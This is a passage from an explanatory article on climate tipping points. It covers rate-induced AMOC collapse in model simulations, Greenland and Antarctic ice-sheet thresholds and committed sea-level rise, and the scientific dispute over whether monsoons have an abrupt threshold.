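Surface water can sink into the deep current only if it is dense enough. Warming makes water lighter at every depth, but it reaches the surface first. In the slow ramp, the deep water had time to warm as well, so both became lighter at the same pace and the surface water could still sink. In the fast ramps, the surface water became lighter much sooner than the deep water and could no longer sink into the current.

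Slow warming also made the Atlantic saltier. Evaporation increased more than rainfall, and the ocean surface between 34°S and 65°N lost an extra 0.069 Sv of fresh water for each degree of warming. At 5.5°C this was 0.38 Sv, almost as much as the 0.45 Sv the modellers had added. Sea ice also retreated, so less of it melted into the northern Atlantic in spring and more open water could lose heat to the air. Around year 770, convection began in the Labrador Sea, which ice had covered until then, and the AMOC soon strengthened by about 3 Sv. The saltier water sank, spread south at depth and left the Atlantic at its southern end. This weakened the salt-advection feedback, but it took centuries. In the fast ramps, the reduced heat loss weakened the AMOC and set off the salt-advection feedback long before these slower changes could build up.

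A model with only five boxes of ocean water illustrates the race between the two effects. Without warming, its strong circulation can exist as long as the freshwater supply stays below 0.486 Sv. If the air over the far north warms by 5°C, the limit falls to 0.342 Sv. With a constant supply of 0.45 Sv, the circulation therefore collapses on the way to 5°C however slowly the warming comes. Van Westen and colleagues then let the supply fall by 0.04 Sv for each degree of warming in the northern ocean, to represent the extra evaporation. After slow warming of the air by 5°C, the northern ocean is 3.17°C warmer, and the supply is

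0.45 − 0.04 × 3.17 = 0.32 Sv

The supply eventually falls below the limit, and the circulation survives if the air warms by 0.01°C a year but collapses at 0.05°C a year. The limit falls as soon as the air warms, but the supply falls only as the ocean warms, so rapid warming leaves the supply above the limit for too long. This is rate-induced tipping, but it differs from the textbook case because the ocean's own temperature helps determine the forcing.

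#### How far the result can be trusted

Stocker and Schmittner found in 1997 that faster growth in carbon dioxide could shut down the circulation in a much simpler ocean model. The CESM ramps are stronger evidence because all three end at the same concentration. The original version of the CESM study compared the slow ramp only with the emissions scenarios, and a referee objected that the scenarios also differ from the ramp in their final level and in their mix of gases and particles. Van Westen and colleagues then added the two fast ramps, and the referee found the case for a rate-induced collapse convincing.

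The main weakness of the ramps is the 0.45 Sv of added fresh water, which is almost 60 times Greenland's present melt. Van Westen and colleagues regard it as a correction for the model's errors, because it moves the simulated circulation closer to its threshold, where they think the real circulation probably is. But nobody knows exactly how large the correction should be, and its size affects the outcome: under intermediate emissions, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 Sv and recovered with 0.18 Sv. The ramps therefore show that the speed of change can decide the outcome for a circulation that is already fragile, but not whether today's AMOC is that fragile.

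Faster warming also did not consistently lower the threshold. Doubling the rate from 2.5 to 5 ppm a year hardly changed the temperature at which the collapse began, and the collapse began at a higher temperature under high emissions than under intermediate emissions. Van Westen and colleagues attribute the difference between the scenarios to their different mixes of gases and particles. A delay before the collapse begins may also contribute, since the temperature rises further during the delay if warming is fast. For this starting state and final concentration, the critical rate in CESM must lie between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year, but the ramps do not narrow the range further.

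Van Westen and colleagues suggest a critical warming rate of 0.29°C per decade for the real world, close to the present 0.27°C. This figure is based on other climate models, in which the surface exchange changes sign at about 2.5°C of warming. That could happen around 2060, and warming from 1.5 to 2.5°C by then means 0.29°C per decade. But this is the average rate of warming in scenarios where a collapse begins, so it does not show that slightly slower warming would be safe.

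### The runs to 2300 and the meaning of collapse

Most climate simulations stop in 2100, which is too early to see the end of a process that takes 50 to 100 years. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), modelling centres around the world run the same scenarios. Drijfhout and colleagues collected the CMIP6 runs that continue to 2300 or 2500 and found 20 sets from ten models.

Under high emissions, the deep northern circulation shut down in all nine models that had extended runs. Under low emissions, roughly in line with the Paris Agreement, it shut down in two of nine. Only two models had extended runs for intermediate emissions. One produced no shutdowns in five runs. The other, a NASA model, produced shutdowns in two of 14 runs that differed only in their starting conditions, so natural variability seems to have determined the outcome.

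The AMOC later shut down in every extended run where it was weaker than about 10 Sv in 2100. Drijfhout and colleagues applied this threshold to the models whose runs end in 2100 and estimated that the AMOC would eventually shut down in 70 per cent of all models under high emissions, 37 per cent under intermediate emissions and 25 per cent under low emissions. These percentages are not probabilities for the real ocean, because many models share the same errors and the 10 Sv threshold comes from a small set of runs. The paper's last paragraph mistakenly gave lower figures, which a *Corrigendum* (2025) corrected to those given here.

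Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*. They studied simulations from 34 CMIP6 models in which carbon dioxide quadrupled abruptly, and from seven in which 0.3 Sv of fresh water was added to the North Atlantic. After 90 years of quadrupled carbon dioxide, the AMOC had weakened by 20 to 81 per cent, averaging 54 per cent, but it had not stopped in any model.

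They attribute this to winds over the Southern Ocean, which continue to draw deep water up. An equal amount of water has to sink elsewhere, either in the Atlantic or in the Pacific or Indian Ocean. A new overturning circulation did appear in the Pacific or Indian Ocean in 91 per cent of the models, but it averaged only about 5 Sv, too little to balance all the rising water, so some sinking in the Atlantic had to continue.

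Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of collapse. Baker and colleagues count a collapse when the flow falls to zero or reverses. Drijfhout and colleagues count a shutdown when the flow at about 1,000 metres falls below 6 Sv and less than 2.5 Sv moves north below the surface mixed layer. If an AMOC of 18 Sv weakens by 81 per cent, the remaining 3.4 Sv is not a collapse by Baker and colleagues' definition, but it meets Drijfhout and colleagues' 6 Sv criterion. An average weakening of 54 per cent leaves 8.3 Sv, which is not a collapse by either definition.

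The weak flow that remains in the runs to 2300 is also a different kind of circulation. It sinks in the subtropics, reaches only 100 to 200 metres deep and brings almost no heat to the latitudes of northern Europe. Heat transport at 26°N falls to 20 to 40 per cent of its present value. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks consider the effect on Europe's climate equivalent to that of a complete collapse. According to The Jerusalem Post, Van Westen also objected to reading the results of Baker and colleagues as proof that the AMOC is resilient.

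The two studies also agree fairly well on timing. Baker and colleagues conclude that a collapse, which their *Author Correction* (2025) specifies as a fall below 6 Sv, is unlikely this century. Drijfhout and colleagues find that convection fails around the middle of this century but that the deep circulation shuts down after 2100. They add that this is too slow to be "abrupt" in the IPCC's sense.

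Meeting either definition of collapse does not establish that a tipping point exists. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) warmed a climate model by up to 10°C and then cooled it again. The AMOC became weak enough to count as collapsed, but it weakened almost in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly when the temperature fell. In that model the circulation behaves like Arctic summer sea ice. Whether a shutdown below 6 Sv is a stock hazard or a threshold hazard can therefore depend on the model.

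### Whether the models are too stable or too unstable

For many years, most specialists thought that climate models made the AMOC too stable. Salinity errors weaken the salt-advection feedback in many models, and tuning may also make the simulated AMOC too stable. Most models also leave out Greenland's growing melt, although *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) indicates that this omission matters less than it might seem. Concern about excessive stability is one reason the IPCC has only medium confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100. It is also the justification for the 0.45 Sv in the CESM ramps.

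Now that so many models produce a shutdown, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks ask whether the latest generation has become too unstable. Drijfhout also led the study of the runs to 2300, which helped to raise the alarm. Their first main reason is that direct measurements do not yet show a clear decline in the AMOC. The second is that some of the latest models warm too much in response to carbon dioxide and react too strongly to the removal of airborne particles, so they may force the circulation too strongly.

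They then look for weak points in the chain of events:

- **The trigger.** If the layers of a model's northern Atlantic are already too distinct, a little warming is enough to stop convection. Coarse models also cannot simulate eddies, swirling currents tens of kilometres across, which might hold heat in places where it has less effect on convection.
- **The link to the deep current.** In the real ocean, eddies may send dense water on longer and more irregular routes to the western edge, which would make the deep current less dependent on convection.
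- **The salt feedback.** On average it is not too strong across the CMIP6 models. But researchers have not yet checked whether it is stronger in the models that collapse than in those that do not.
- **The atmosphere's response.** Scientists have demonstrated the compensating increase in atmospheric heat transport for natural fluctuations in a steady climate. It may be less effective while the ocean is taking up heat.

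Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks propose tests rather than claim that the models are probably too unstable. The first test compares the models' temperature and salinity profiles with those observed at the convection sites. The two criticisms are compatible, because a model can have both a salt feedback that is too weak and a trigger that is too sensitive. These errors may partly cancel. If they do, correcting only the salt balance, as the added water in CESM is meant to do, could make the model's AMOC more fragile than the real one. The direction of the overall error is unknown, so the percentages from the runs to 2300 could be too high or too low.

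### The boundary between recovery and collapse

A weak AMOC may be on its way to collapse or about to recover, and its strength alone does not determine which. In the previous section's worked example, the unstable state marked the boundary between the two outcomes. *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues, 2026) identifies the corresponding state in CESM's ocean model, with no added fresh water and with the atmosphere and sea ice kept fixed.

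An unstable state is hard to find because a simulation moves away from it. Börner and colleagues began with two versions of the ocean, one with a strong circulation of 21 Sv and one with none. They averaged the two, ran the model forward and noted which state it approached. By repeating this step, they obtained two nearly identical oceans that ended up in opposite states. They let both run until they began to separate, then repeated the averaging. After about 1,050 model years, the path between them settled at a flow of around 3.2 Sv.

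At this boundary, convection has stopped in the Labrador Sea but continues in part of the Nordic Seas, where it maintains a weak overturning. Cooling, which makes surface water denser, almost exactly balances the fresh water that makes it lighter. The AMOC recovered when this balance shifted towards denser water and collapsed when it shifted towards lighter water. This supports the measure that van Westen and colleagues used to date the beginning of a collapse, although Börner and colleagues caution that the balance depends on the region chosen and may not be exactly zero at the boundary.

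The result also casts doubt on defining collapse by a fixed circulation strength. Two of the simulated oceans began at 7.6 and 7.2 Sv, and both fell below 4 Sv within five years. One then returned to the strong circulation, and the other collapsed. The boundary between recovery and collapse may lie elsewhere in a model where the atmosphere and sea ice can respond, and it will move as carbon dioxide rises.

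### Stock, rate or both

The three CESM ramps ended at the same carbon dioxide concentration, so the rate of increase determined whether the circulation collapsed. But a high rate was not enough. In both fast ramps the concentration rose at a constant rate from the first year, yet the collapse began only when warming had reached 2°C. Under low emissions, where warming stayed below 2°C, the circulation recovered. A rapid rise does lasting harm to the circulation only if it continues long enough to add a substantial amount of carbon dioxide.

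Slowing the rise in concentrations can also come too late to prevent a collapse. In the intermediate scenario, concentrations stopped rising in 2100, but the collapse began around 2110 because the surface water had already become too light compared with the deep ocean.

The stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere may also determine whether a collapse is permanent. *AMOC collapse could turn Southern Ocean into carbon source* (PIK, 2026) describes simulations in which researchers let the climate settle at different carbon dioxide concentrations and then shut down the AMOC by adding fresh water. At 280 ppm, the circulation recovered once the fresh water stopped, but at 350 ppm or more it stayed off, according to ECO Magazine's article of the same name. Today's concentration is well above 350 ppm. The shutdown also released carbon from the Southern Ocean over several centuries, which increased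 the atmospheric stock and added 0.2°C of warming.

This finding is compatible with the slow CESM ramp, where warming made the strong circulation more stable. A strong and a collapsed circulation can both become more stable at the same time, which would make the AMOC harder to stop and harder to restart. However, the two findings come from different models, and nobody has shown that both hold in the same one.

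Under realistic emissions, the effects of the stock and its rate of increase are difficult to separate because both are high. *Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm* (Cini, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, under high emissions, the AMOC in its model has almost no chance of collapsing this century, a 20 per cent chance by 2150 and 95 per cent by 2200. Over that period, the accumulated forcing grows and the ocean's response lags further behind it, so either could explain the rising probability.

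Some studies, including *The effects of a constructed closure of the Bering Strait* (2026), seek a "safe carbon budget" for the AMOC. Such a budget treats the AMOC's threshold as a fixed amount of carbon dioxide. If the CESM ramps are a good guide, the safe amount also depends on how quickly people emit it. At 0.5 ppm a year, today's concentration would take about 290 years to reach twice the pre-industrial level, and at 2.6 ppm a year it would take about 55. Peak warming from carbon dioxide would be much the same either way, but the AMOC might collapse only on the faster path.

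## Simulations of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets

In the models, the AMOC takes about a century to shut down, but an ice sheet can take thousands of years to melt. Researchers therefore have to simulate ice sheets over much longer periods, in which the rock underneath also moves. Greenland holds enough ice to raise global sea level by 7.4 metres, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025), and Antarctica holds about eight times as much.

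### How ice loss can sustain itself

An ice sheet gains mass from snowfall and loses it by melting and shedding icebergs. In Greenland, the most important self-reinforcing feedback is the melt–elevation feedback. Air is warmer at lower altitudes, by about 6°C per kilometre in one of the Greenland models described below. If warming thins the ice by 100 metres, the surface sinks into air that is about 0.6°C warmer, so it melts faster and sinks further. Melting also darkens the surface, which then absorbs more sunlight.

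Other processes stabilize the ice sheet. Warmer air brings more snow, and the rock beneath thinning ice slowly rises, lifting the surface back towards colder air. Kypke, Montoya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chaotic fluctuations in Greenland ice streams limit predictability of ice sheet collapse* that at the tipping point these processes become too weak to balance the self-reinforcing ones, and the ice sheet keeps shrinking without further warming.

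Antarctica is so cold that its surface still melts very little. It loses ice mainly at the coast, where glaciers flow into the sea and form floating ice shelves. Much of West Antarctica rests on rock below sea level, and in many places this bed gets deeper inland. Feldmann, Klose and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-induced tipping of ice sheets due to visco-elastic Earth response*, describe how a glacier on such a bed can begin a runaway retreat:

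1. Warm seawater melts the underside of the ice shelf and thins it.
2. The thinner shelf holds back the glacier less, so the glacier flows faster and becomes thinner itself.
3. The grounding line, where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float, moves inland.
4. The grounding line is now on a deeper part of the bed. The flow of ice across it rises steeply with depth, so the glacier loses more ice, thins and retreats again.

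Where the bed deepens inland, the retreat of an ice sheet can sustain itself, a process glaciologists call marine ice sheet instability. On a slope like the one under Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, the bed deepens by about 3 metres for each kilometre of retreat. The retreat slows or stops where the bed rises inland.

An ice shelf slows retreat if it is wedged between the sides of a bay or caught on a high point of the seabed, because it then pushes back against the glacier. If this buttressing is strong enough, it can hold the grounding line in place even on a bed that deepens inland. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) points out that some parts of the ice sheet may therefore have no threshold and respond almost linearly to water temperature. Rising bedrock also slows retreat by making the water at the grounding line shallower.

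### Eighteen Antarctic basins

In *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026) used the Parallel Ice Sheet Model (PISM) to look for thresholds in 18 drainage basins, each a region whose ice flows to the same stretch of coast. They started from an ice sheet in balance with the pre-industrial climate and raised the global temperature by 0.0001°C a year, or one degree in 10,000 years. At each full degree, they also held the temperature constant until the ice stopped changing. These runs lasted at least 20,000 years, and 50,000 years for warming above 6°C.

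The real world is warming about 270 times as fast as the simulated one. The slow simulated warming keeps the ice close to equilibrium, as in the hosing experiments with the AMOC, so the results are not forecasts of sea level in any particular year.

Some basins, such as Abbot/Venable in West Antarctica, lost ice roughly in proportion to the warming or in several small steps. Others hardly changed over a wide range of temperatures and then lost nearly all their ice with very little additional warming. A third group lost ice suddenly at one level of warming and gradually at others.

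The lowest thresholds are in West Antarctica. The basin that contains Thwaites and Pine Island Glaciers lost about 70 per cent of its ice in the run held at 1°C, enough to raise sea level by 0.9 metres. For West Antarctica as a whole, crossing a first threshold that may be as low as 1–2°C eventually leads to the loss of about 40 per cent of the marine ice, or 2.1 metres of sea-level rise. Present warming of 1.37°C is within that range.

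In East Antarctica, the Wilkes basin lost 40 per cent of its ice at 2–3°C of warming, enough to raise sea level by about 1.2 metres. A relatively small body of ice at the basin's coast acts as a plug, and losing it can start a self-sustaining retreat. At a second threshold of 6–7°C, the basin lost a further 30 per cent, equivalent to 0.9 metres of sea-level rise. Above 4–5°C, part of the neighbouring Victoria Land basin also drained through Wilkes, adding about half a metre to sea level.

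The Totten basin reached its threshold only above 6°C, but then lost nearly all its ice. An earlier abstract of the study, Winkelmann and colleagues (2025), gave the loss as 90 per cent or more, equal to 6 metres of sea-level rise. In the published paper, Totten is one of nine East Antarctic basins with thresholds above 6°C, which together account for more than 26 metres of sea-level rise.

Not all of these "critical" temperatures are tipping points. Winkelmann and colleagues define a basin's critical level as the one-degree interval in which it loses the most ice, if that loss exceeds those in the surrounding intervals by at least 15 per cent of the original ice. All 18 basins meet this test, including those that decline gradually. The Ronne basin in West Antarctica appears both as an example of gradual decline and in the list of basins closest to their tipping points. The differences between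 basins are therefore more informative than the number of critical levels.

It is also uncertain whether Thwaites and Pine Island have already tipped. Two companion studies from 2023, which Winkelmann and colleagues cite, found no sign that Antarctica's grounding lines are unstable in their present position, but could not rule out that today's climate, if it persisted, would start an irreversible retreat within centuries. Even without further climate change, a glacier that is stable now can later retreat to a position where it is unstable.

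*Sequence of abrupt transitions in Antarctic drainage basins before and during the Mid-Pleistocene Transition* simulated the past three million years and also found rapid transitions in the Thwaites, Ronne and Ross basins, but a gradual response in the Wilkes basin. The Wilkes threshold may lie beyond the climates the runs covered, or the difference may come from the models themselves. The evidence for a threshold is therefore stronger for West Antarctica than for Wilkes.

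### Greenland's threshold

Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, compared two models, a version of PISM and a model called Yelmo. They warmed Greenland until 2100, then either held the temperature constant or lowered it, and followed the ice for 100,000 years. To convert Greenland's summer warming since 1980–2000 into global warming since pre-industrial times, they used

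global warming = 0.5°C + (Greenland summer warming ÷ 1.19)

In the ice-sheet model Yelmo, Greenland lost almost all its ice once its summers warmed by more than 1.4°C, or 1.7°C of global warming. In another model, PISM, the threshold was 2.2°C of summer warming, or about 2.3°C globally.

The models also differ in how the ice sheet declines. Yelmo has two stable states, one close to today's ice sheet and one with almost no ice. PISM has several more in between, with 50 to 90 per cent of today's ice, in which the ice in the southwest has partly or completely melted. In one PISM run, the ice sheet lost 40 per cent of its volume and then recovered to about 75 per cent of today's volume, because the rising bedrock lifted its surface back into colder air. Without bedrock uplift, PISM had fewer intermediate states. But Yelmo calculates uplift in the same way and has no intermediate states, so the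 difference must also depend on how the models represent the ice and the atmosphere.

#### Overshooting the threshold

In the first set of overshoot runs, global warming peaked in 2100, at up to about 6.4°C, and reached its final level by 2200. In both models, only the final temperature affected how much ice remained in the long run. If warming fell to 1.5°C or less by 2200, long-term sea-level rise stayed below 1 metre regardless of the peak. This agrees with the simple overshoot theory, in which a slow system can go through a large overshoot without tipping if the overshoot is short enough.

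Slower cooling after an overshoot causes more sea-level rise, even if the Greenland ice sheet eventually regrows. Bochow and colleagues simulated cooling to 0.5°C above pre-industrial levels over different periods. When cooling took less than 500 years, the sea rose by about half a metre before the ice began to recover. When it took 1,000 years, the temporary rise was below 1.25 metres. When it took 5,000 years or more, the whole ice sheet could disappear first, raising the sea by 7 metres. In the Yelmo model, ice that had disappeared completely did not fully regrow at temperatures up to half a degree below the threshold, an example of hysteresis.

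In the models, Greenland's ice could survive an overshoot, but cooling the world within a few centuries would require removing more carbon dioxide than may be feasible.

#### How long a collapse can take to begin

In a 2025 manuscript, Kypke and colleagues used Yelmo to test whether faster warming could tip Greenland below its usual threshold. Under very slow warming, the threshold was 1.28°C of summer warming above the present, or about 1.6°C of global warming by Bochow and colleagues' conversion. They ran another 105 simulations, combining seven final temperatures, five rates of warming and three starting states. Each simulation held its final temperature constant for 400,000 years.

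In some runs the ice sheet collapsed at only 1.10 to 1.25°C, as expected with rate-induced tipping. But Kypke and colleagues found no critical rate below which the ice was safe, and faster warming sometimes delayed the collapse. In two runs that warmed the same starting state to 1.25°C, the ice collapsed after about 100,000 years when the warming was slow and after about 300,000 years when it was ten times as fast.

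Kypke and colleagues trace this to two neighbouring ice streams in northern Greenland, which alternate between fast flow and near standstill. The streams disturb each other, so their cycles are irregular. The collapse begins in the same region. They suggest that the ice sheet is in a chaotic transient, a temporary state that can last for a very long and unpredictable time. No real climate stays constant for hundreds of thousands of years, so the collapse dates have little practical meaning. But an ice sheet that looks stable for 100,000 model years may still be above its threshold, which makes the threshold harder to locate even in a single model.

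The range of estimates is wider than the results of these two models and extends up to 3.4°C. Models can differ partly because of the land under the ice. *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt* (2025) links the threshold for complete melting to the shape of that land.

### Rising bedrock and the rate of warming

Bedrock responds to changes in the weight of the ice much faster in some parts of Antarctica than in others. The hot, soft mantle rock beneath the coast around Thwaites adjusts within decades to centuries, while the colder, stiffer mantle beneath East Antarctica responds much more slowly. Wullenweber, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of Earth structure on Antarctic ice sheet tipping thresholds*, put the variation across the continent at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

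Feldmann and colleagues examined how movement of the bed affects an idealized glacier about as wide as Thwaites, combining four values for the stiffness of the mantle with four for the thickness of the rigid rock above it. They raised the melt rate under the ice shelf slowly, by 1 metre a year every 100,000 years. Runaway retreat began at a melt rate of 0.8 metres a year on a bed that could not move, and at 1.5 metres a year with rock like East Antarctica's. Rock like West Antarctica's raised the threshold more than ten times as much as rock like East Antarctica's did.

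They then applied the practical test that Ritchie and colleagues proposed for rate-induced tipping, raising the melt rate in a single step to a level below each threshold. In half of the 16 cases, the glacier collapsed because the rock had no time to rise. The threshold fell by up to 80 per cent where a stiff mantle lay beneath a thin outer layer. This figure is extreme, since no real ocean warms instantly. More worryingly, rising bedrock did not stop a runaway retreat in any of the simulations. It can prevent the retreat from starting, but after that the ice moves too fast for the rock to catch up.

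The warming rate also matters in simulations of Antarctica. In *Rate-induced tipping in marine-based regions of the Antarctic ice sheet*, rapid warming lowers the thresholds of East Antarctica's deep basins by as much as 0.8°C, and even rates slower than today's can cause rate-induced tipping. West Antarctica also has a threshold in that study, but it is unlikely to tip early because its bedrock rises so quickly. Wullenweber and colleagues likewise find that fast warming lowers the thresholds most where the rock is stiff.

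Winkelmann and colleagues' simulations warmed slowly, so their thresholds may be too high for East Antarctica. Lowering the first threshold of the Wilkes basin by the full 0.8°C would move it from 2–3°C to 1.2–2.2°C, a range that includes present warming. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different models, and 0.8°C is the largest reduction for any mantle stiffness tested. But it shows that a threshold from an equilibrium simulation is not necessarily a safe limit when warming is fast.

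The description of the rock under the ice is also uncertain. Ice-sheet models usually idealize its deformation (Coonin, 2026). In tests by Winkelmann and colleagues, softer rock slowed the retreat and raised the thresholds by less than 1°C.

### Other uncertainties in the models

How fast glaciers slide over their beds helps determine whether runaway retreat begins. Their speed depends on sediment, friction and the flow of meltwater beneath kilometres of ice, where researchers have few measurements. Ehrenfeucht, Albrecht and colleagues are testing how much these conditions change the thresholds in *Basal environment uncertainty and the triggering of Antarctic Ice Sheet tipping points* (2026).

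How a model represents the water beneath the ice can greatly affect when the ice reaches a tipping point. *Subglacial water amplifies Antarctic contributions to sea-level rise* compares several representations in simulations up to 2300. In the basin of Thwaites and Pine Island, one version reached a tipping point around 2095, while two others reached it in 2185 and 2215. In most versions, the grounding line retreated about 60 kilometres by 2300. In one, it retreated more than 300 kilometres, including over 100 kilometres in a single decade around 2280.

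Most long simulations also leave out processes that could matter. Tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight once the ice shelf in front of them is gone, exposing further cliffs behind. Winkelmann and colleagues did not include cliff collapse, and observations of it are scarce. The possibility of such collapse is a major reason why the IPCC could not rule out 7 to 14 metres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2300. But a rigid mass of icebergs and sea ice in front of the cliffs might support them.

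Winkelmann and colleagues also simplified the link between global and Antarctic temperatures. For each degree of global warming, they warmed the air over Antarctica by 1.8°C and the ocean at intermediate depths by 0.7°C. Both values are at the low end of the ranges from other climate models, which are 1.8 to 2.3°C for the air and 0.7 to 1.0°C for the ocean. With higher values, the same ice loss would occur at a lower global temperature.

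The researchers lacked the computing time to test every assumption in every run. In the tests they ran, changes in snowfall moved the thresholds by about half a degree, and plausible changes in surface melting moved them by no more than about one degree. At 2°C of warming, different settings changed the speed of ice loss, but all the runs approached one of two similar final states. The eventual loss is therefore more certain than its timing in this model.

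### Committed sea-level rise

Commitment is future change that is already unavoidable, or nearly so, although little of it is visible yet. Sea level rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1901 and 1990 and by 4.5 millimetres in 2023, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets*. At the 2023 rate, it would rise 45 centimetres in a century, but crossing the first West Antarctic threshold would alone commit the world to 2.1 metres of rise.

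The rate at which committed ice loss raises sea level depends on how long the loss takes. The table shows the average rate for each ice sheet, calculated by dividing the total rise by the shortest, central and longest timescales in the 2022 assessment of tipping elements.

| Committed loss | Total rise | Average a year, shortest timescale | Average a year, central timescale | Average a year, longest timescale |
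|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Antarctic ice past the first threshold | 2.1 m | 4.2 mm (500 years) | 1.1 mm (2,000 years) | 0.2 mm (13,000 years) |
| All of Greenland's ice | 7.4 m | 7.4 mm (1,000 years) | 0.7 mm (10,000 years) | 0.5 mm (15,000 years) |

On the central timescales, each ice sheet would raise sea level by about a millimetre a year or less, well below the total rise in 2023. Someone who lived for 80 years after West Antarctica crossed its threshold would see about 8 centimetres of the eventual 2.1-metre rise. Ice loss would be uneven, so these averages indicate only the approximate size of the rise.

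Forecasts that end in 2100 leave out most of the committed rise. Winkelmann and colleagues report median projections of only 11 to 12 centimetres for Antarctica's contribution by then, with a likely range of 3 to 34 centimetres. A larger collapse could also happen faster than the central timescale. PIK's *Scientists say next few years vital* (2025) describes simulations in which slightly more ocean warming leads to four metres of sea-level rise over hundreds of years. Over 500 years, that would average 8 millimetres a year, nearly twice the total rate of sea-level rise in 2023.

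The pace of ice loss also matters for the AMOC. Sinet and colleagues' model of Greenland and the AMOC adds fresh water to the ocean in proportion to the rate of ice loss, not the total amount lost. If all of Greenland's ice melted evenly over 10,000 years, it would supply less than 0.01 Sv, close to the present melt rate. Over 1,000 years, it would supply about 0.085 Sv.

An ice sheet can lose ice through a self-sustaining process without changing abruptly on a human timescale, although a single glacier might retreat quickly for a decade or two. Winkelmann says in PIK's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) that "crossing a tipping point doesn't mean immediate collapse." *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* makes the same distinction by calling ice sheets "non-Gladwellian" tipping elements, after Malcolm Gladwell, whose book *The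 Tipping Point* popularized the idea of sudden change.

For people on the coast, a slow collapse could look much like a stock hazard, with the sea a little higher each year. The difference would become clear only after warming stopped. Ice in a basin without a threshold would eventually settle at a size that matched the new temperature, and a small cooling would bring some of it back, but in a basin that had tipped, the retreat would continue until the grounding line reached rising ground. West Antarctica would probably not regrow to its present extent until the world was at least one degree colder than before industrialization.

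## The dispute over whether monsoons have a threshold

Researchers disagree about whether monsoons have a threshold at all. Most accept that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets have thresholds, but disagree about where they lie. A monsoon is a seasonal wind system that carries moist ocean air over land in summer and brings much of the year's rain. Some researchers think a gradual change in air pollution, land use or climate could shut a monsoon down abruptly. Others expect it only to weaken or strengthen gradually.

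### The moisture-advection feedback

In summer, land warms faster than the sea, so moist air flows inland. Its water vapour condenses into rain and releases latent heat. This warms the air over land further, which strengthens the wind and brings in more moisture. Climate scientists call this loop the moisture-advection feedback (advection is transport by the wind).

Levermann, Schewe and colleagues (2009), in *Basic mechanism for abrupt monsoon transitions*, built a deliberately minimal model around this feedback. Two processes in the model remove heat. The wind brings in cooler ocean air, and the air over land loses more energy by radiation than it gains. With every quantity scaled to remove its units, the model comes down to

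lp − w² + r = 0

p = w ÷ (1 + w)

Here w is the wind speed, p is rainfall as a fraction of its upper limit, l is the strength of the latent heating, and r is net radiation, which is negative when the air loses heat. The first equation, the heat budget, contains w² because the wind is proportional to the temperature difference between land and sea, so a wind twice as strong goes with twice the difference and removes four times as much heat. In the second equation, rainfall levels off in strong winds because the air over land cannot become moister than the ocean air that supplies it.

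Suppose that l is 8. The heat from rain, minus the heat that the wind removes, is 2.4 at a wind speed of 0.5, peaks at 3.0 at a speed of 1 and falls to 1.3 at a speed of 2. The monsoon can therefore make up for a radiative loss of at most 3. If the loss is 2, the wind settles at 1.76 and rainfall at 64 per cent of its limit. There is also an unstable state at a wind speed of 0.36, and the monsoon dies out if the wind drops below that speed. As the loss grows to 3, the stable wind speed drops to 1 and rainfall to 50 per cent of its limit. At any greater loss, no wind speed balances the heat budget, and the monsoon stops. This is the same kind of fold as in the worked example of how slow build-up causes sudden change.

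For any value of l, the critical wind speed satisfies w(w + 1)² = l/2, and the critical radiation is −w²(2w + 1). Levermann and colleagues put l at around 10,000 for real monsoons. At that value, rainfall is still at 94 per cent of its limit just before the monsoon stops, so rainfall totals would give almost no warning.

Levermann and colleagues estimated the threshold in net radiation for six monsoons from weather data for 1948–2007. Net radiation was above the threshold in West Africa, China and the Bay of Bengal. In India, North America and Australia, the range of observed values overlapped with the estimated range of the threshold. None of these monsoons shut down during the 60 years, so the overlap mainly shows how imprecise the estimates are. Allowing for evaporation from the land moved the thresholds further from the observed values.

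Levermann and colleagues found that the threshold remained when they added evaporation, clouds, steady trade winds or an extra radiative feedback, as long as none of these dominated the heat budget. The result assumes that moisture transport dominates that budget, and they called for tests with comprehensive climate models. An anonymous referee, quoted in *Author response to interactive comment* (Schewe, Levermann and Cheng, 2011), found the model too simplistic to explain monsoon transitions and valid only once a monsoon has developed.

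### The cooling of rising air

The strongest challenge came from Boos and Storelvmo (2016), in *Near-linear response of mean monsoon strength to a broad range of radiative forcings*. Air that flows inland has to rise, and rising air expands and cools. A stronger monsoon lifts more air, so this cooling grows along with the heat from rain. The 2009 model has no separate term for this cooling.

Boos and Storelvmo used a standard simplified model of the tropical atmosphere that includes the cooling. In the model, rainfall depends on the net energy that radiation, evaporation and direct heating from the ground supply to the air over land. When this supply is negative, dry air sinks over the land and flows out to sea. When it becomes positive, rain begins and increases smoothly.

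Boos and Storelvmo then set the cooling to zero and made a minor change to match the 2009 model. Rain now continued at negative values of the energy supply, down to −61.3 watts per square metre. Below that level the equations had no solution, so the monsoon would stop abruptly. Removing the cooling had brought back the threshold. They call omitting the cooling a fundamental error because it is one of the largest terms in the tropical heat budget.

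### The assumption that divides them

Levermann, Petoukhov and colleagues replied in *Abrupt monsoon transitions as seen in paleorecords can be explained by moisture-advection feedback* (2016) that the cooling removes the jump only if it uses up nearly all the heat that rain releases. They argued that neither observations nor theory supports such a large effect, because a monsoon depends mainly on this latent heat.

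Subtracting a cooling term, cw, from the heat budget in the 2009 equations, with l kept at 8, shows why the share matters so much. In a weak monsoon, rain releases about 8w of heat, so at c = 4 the cooling removes half of it.

| Share of rain's heat used up by cooling in a weak monsoon | Radiative loss at which the monsoon stops | Rainfall just before it stops, as a share of its limit |
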